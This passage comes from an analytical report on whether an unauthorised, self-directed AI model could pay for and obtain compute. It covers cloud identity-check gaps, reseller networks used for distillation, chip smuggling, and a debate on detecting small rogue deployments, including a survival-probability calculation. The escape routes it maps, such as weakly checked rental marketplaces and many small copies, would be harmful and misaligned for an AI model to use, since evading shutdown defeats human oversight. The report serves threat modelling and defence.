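Another North Korean campaign, called FaceStealer, took more than $400 million over 18 months by luring people into fake video meetings. Greig reports that when the FBI announced in November 2026 that it had disrupted the campaign, it still had not identified the first victim. The thefts averaged about $22 million a month, enough to rent about 6,000 GB300s at $5 an hour each. Because the campaign stole from many separate people, it could take a lot of money before anyone stopped it.

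### Identity checks for people who rent computers

Banks and most exchanges must establish who their customers are, through "know-your-customer" checks. Companies that rent out computers generally have no such duty, although they must obey sanctions and export controls.

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for infrastructure-as-a-service providers, which rent out computing over the internet. These providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers used their machines for large AI training runs. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) adds that the Secretary of Commerce could restrict customers from particular countries. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*,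 the proposal also includes audits, government approval of each provider's identification programme, and civil and criminal penalties.

Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on "Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities" and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rule rests on two executive orders. The requirement to report AI training came from President Biden's AI order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. The identity checks came from a separate 2021 order on malicious cyber activity, which the rescission left in place. The department could therefore still introduce the checks, but it appears not to have issued a final rule by late 2026, and the proposal isn't binding without one.

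Even in force, the rule would miss a good deal:

- It requires full identity checks only for foreign customers. Parks lived in Nebraska.
- The AI reports cover training, and a stolen model that only answers requests does none.
- It applies to US providers and their resellers, so customers could go to a company elsewhere.
- A verified name doesn't establish what the customer is running.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) presents the proposed rule mainly as a way to detect foreign cyberattacks, so its poor fit to this problem is unsurprising. Identity checks would still help after a theft, because a provider that found a suspicious machine could question a real person, and several providers could discover that they had the same customer.

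#### How sellers differ

Without a common rule, each seller decides what to ask of customers. The largest cloud companies usually require a payment card or an approved invoice account, and they limit how many accelerators a new customer can start. Smaller, specialist GPU companies often ask little of someone who wants one machine but negotiate a contract with anyone who wants a cluster.

Checks vary most among rental marketplaces, which connect customers with many separate owners of hardware. The company that takes the payment may never see the machine, and the owner may never learn the customer's name. Each might assume the other has checked the customer. Resellers create a similar gap, because the provider's records show the reseller as the customer.

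In an online debate about this question, one AI researcher said they had rented three machines with eight H100s each without any identity check. Together the machines would have had about 1.9 terabytes of memory, slightly more than the size of Kimi K3's files, though H100s are old chips that would run the model poorly. This suggests that the smallest deployments face little scrutiny when renting hardware, but a single report doesn't show how common such rentals are or whether that seller has since changed its practice.

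### Networks of accounts and resellers

Companies have maintained networks of accounts for a year or more to use American models without permission, according to *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of collecting billions of tokens from American models to train their own. Moonshot allegedly used text from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

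The agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024, almost two years before the advisory. The advisory says DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. The dates for Moonshot are easier to reconcile. They run from mid-2025 to the training of K3, which came out in July 2026, so the activity lasted about a year even on a cautious reading.

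American AI companies don't offer their services in China, so the Chinese companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as transfer stations, and through services that combine many models and hide the user's identity. Teams of developers also shared premium subscriptions. When one route closed, their software switched to another.

The payments would have attracted little attention. Claude Opus 4.5 launched at $25 per million output tokens, so a billion tokens of answers cost $25,000. A company could collect several billion tokens for less than a month's rent on one rack, and could split the bill among hundreds of accounts.

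The way people used the accounts was a better clue. The agencies advise AI companies to look for three signs:

- an account that uses far more than its subscription would normally support
- a new account that goes straight to its maximum allowance, without the slow start of an ordinary customer
- a personal account that handles as much traffic as a large business

They also want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records, because the campaigns spread out their requests so that no single company would see the whole pattern.

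Only part of this applies to a stolen model on rented accelerators. A cloud provider normally can't read its customers' requests, as the AI companies could. An ordinary customer of a GPU company may also rent one machine and run it at full capacity from the first day. A distillation campaign needs many accounts because developers keep closing them, while someone with stolen weights needs only one that stays open. The advisory is therefore better evidence of how long resellers can conceal a customer than of how soon a cloud company would find one.

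### Buying the hardware

Someone who buys a server has to satisfy the seller only once, rather than depend on a provider every day as a renter does, but needs far more money at the start. At the ownership cost of $2.26 per chip-hour, eight B300s cost about $160,000 a year, including power and building space, so the server probably costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy.

Chip smuggling is the closest documented example of buyers hiding what they want hardware for. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, and people have tried to evade the restrictions by giving sellers or customs officers false information about the goods or their destination.

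In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in one such case. Prosecutors said that the owner and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At $27,000 to $40,000 per chip, that is roughly 4,000 to 6,000 accelerators. More than $50 million of the funding came by bank transfer from China, so banks handled payments relevant to the investigation. The group still bought enough chips for hundreds of eight-chip machines over those eight months.

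Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The authorities were examining servers worth about $390 million, which went on to Malaysia and perhaps further.

These cases may be a small part of all the smuggling. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand accelerators into China in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000, more than 20 times the number in the Texas case. The range is wide because little of the smuggling can be measured directly.

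An unauthorised deployment could be harder to find than a smuggling ring, because it doesn't have to send chips across a border. Customs officers and export investigators look for goods going to a forbidden country. If a company in Ohio buys one server and installs it there, the sale breaks no export rule, and the seller has no reason to ask what model it will run. But Nvidia and a few server makers supply most of the market, and they would want to know why an unfamiliar company needed thousands of chips.

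### Could defenders cut off payment and supply?

AI researchers disagree about how effective these controls could be against a model acting for itself. Some think it would be hard to stop a model earning money through crime, but that governments could fairly easily stop it paying for computing. They also argue that larger deployments, which could do the most harm, should be the easiest to find and shut down, because a thousand agents send more requests, make more payments and leave more evidence than ten.

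Others think that AI agents with roughly human ability would be difficult to eliminate completely, even if governments tried hard. Offices, universities and homes all over the world have accelerators, and nobody keeps a list of them. To block every purchase and rental of an eight-chip machine, governments would have to regulate a large and mostly lawful market, and some countries might refuse. They compare such agents to insurgencies and hacker groups, which often survive long campaigns against them.

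The two sides agree more than they seem to. The second group doesn't expect unauthorised models to obtain even 5% of the world's accelerators. Five percent of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about a million H100-equivalents, or 400,000 GB300s. Renting that many GB300s at $5 an hour each would cost almost $1.5 billion a month, which nobody could spend without the chip industry knowing. The second group also expects such models to be in a worse position as manufacturers track new chips more carefully.

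What remains in dispute is the small deployments, and here a simple calculation favours the second group. Suppose 100 separate copies of a model each run on eight accelerators, and defenders have a 95% chance of finding any one of them within a year. They would remove about 95 copies, and with them nearly all of the computing power. But the chance that at least one copy survives is:

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> = 99.4%

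This assumes that finding one copy doesn't help with the others. But finding one would expose others that used the same wallet, reseller or supplier, which is the main reason for payment companies and cloud providers to share records. The surviving copies would also need a steady income to replace lost ones. If defenders shut copies down faster than the survivors could pay for new ones, the number of copies would shrink towards zero, though this might take years.

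The first group is probably right about what governments could do about payments but too optimistic about what they do now. A freeze works within an hour for stablecoins but hardly works for bitcoin. The American identity rule is still a proposal, and some sellers have rented out powerful machines without asking for the customer's name. Stronger checks would mostly affect deployments of a rack or more, where the seller already has commercial reasons to ask questions.

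How much a few surviving deployments matter depends on what the rest of the world is doing. While leading laboratories keep advancing, a model on a handful of machines falls further behind them every month. The risk grows if governments slow AI development for safety, because an unauthorised model could keep improving itself in the meantime. One researcher guessed that having fairly powerful models at large would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The opposing argument is that any coalition able to restrain the largest AI companies could also restrict the supply of chips to everyone else. That seems plausible for new chips, but dealing with the millions already sold would take much longer.
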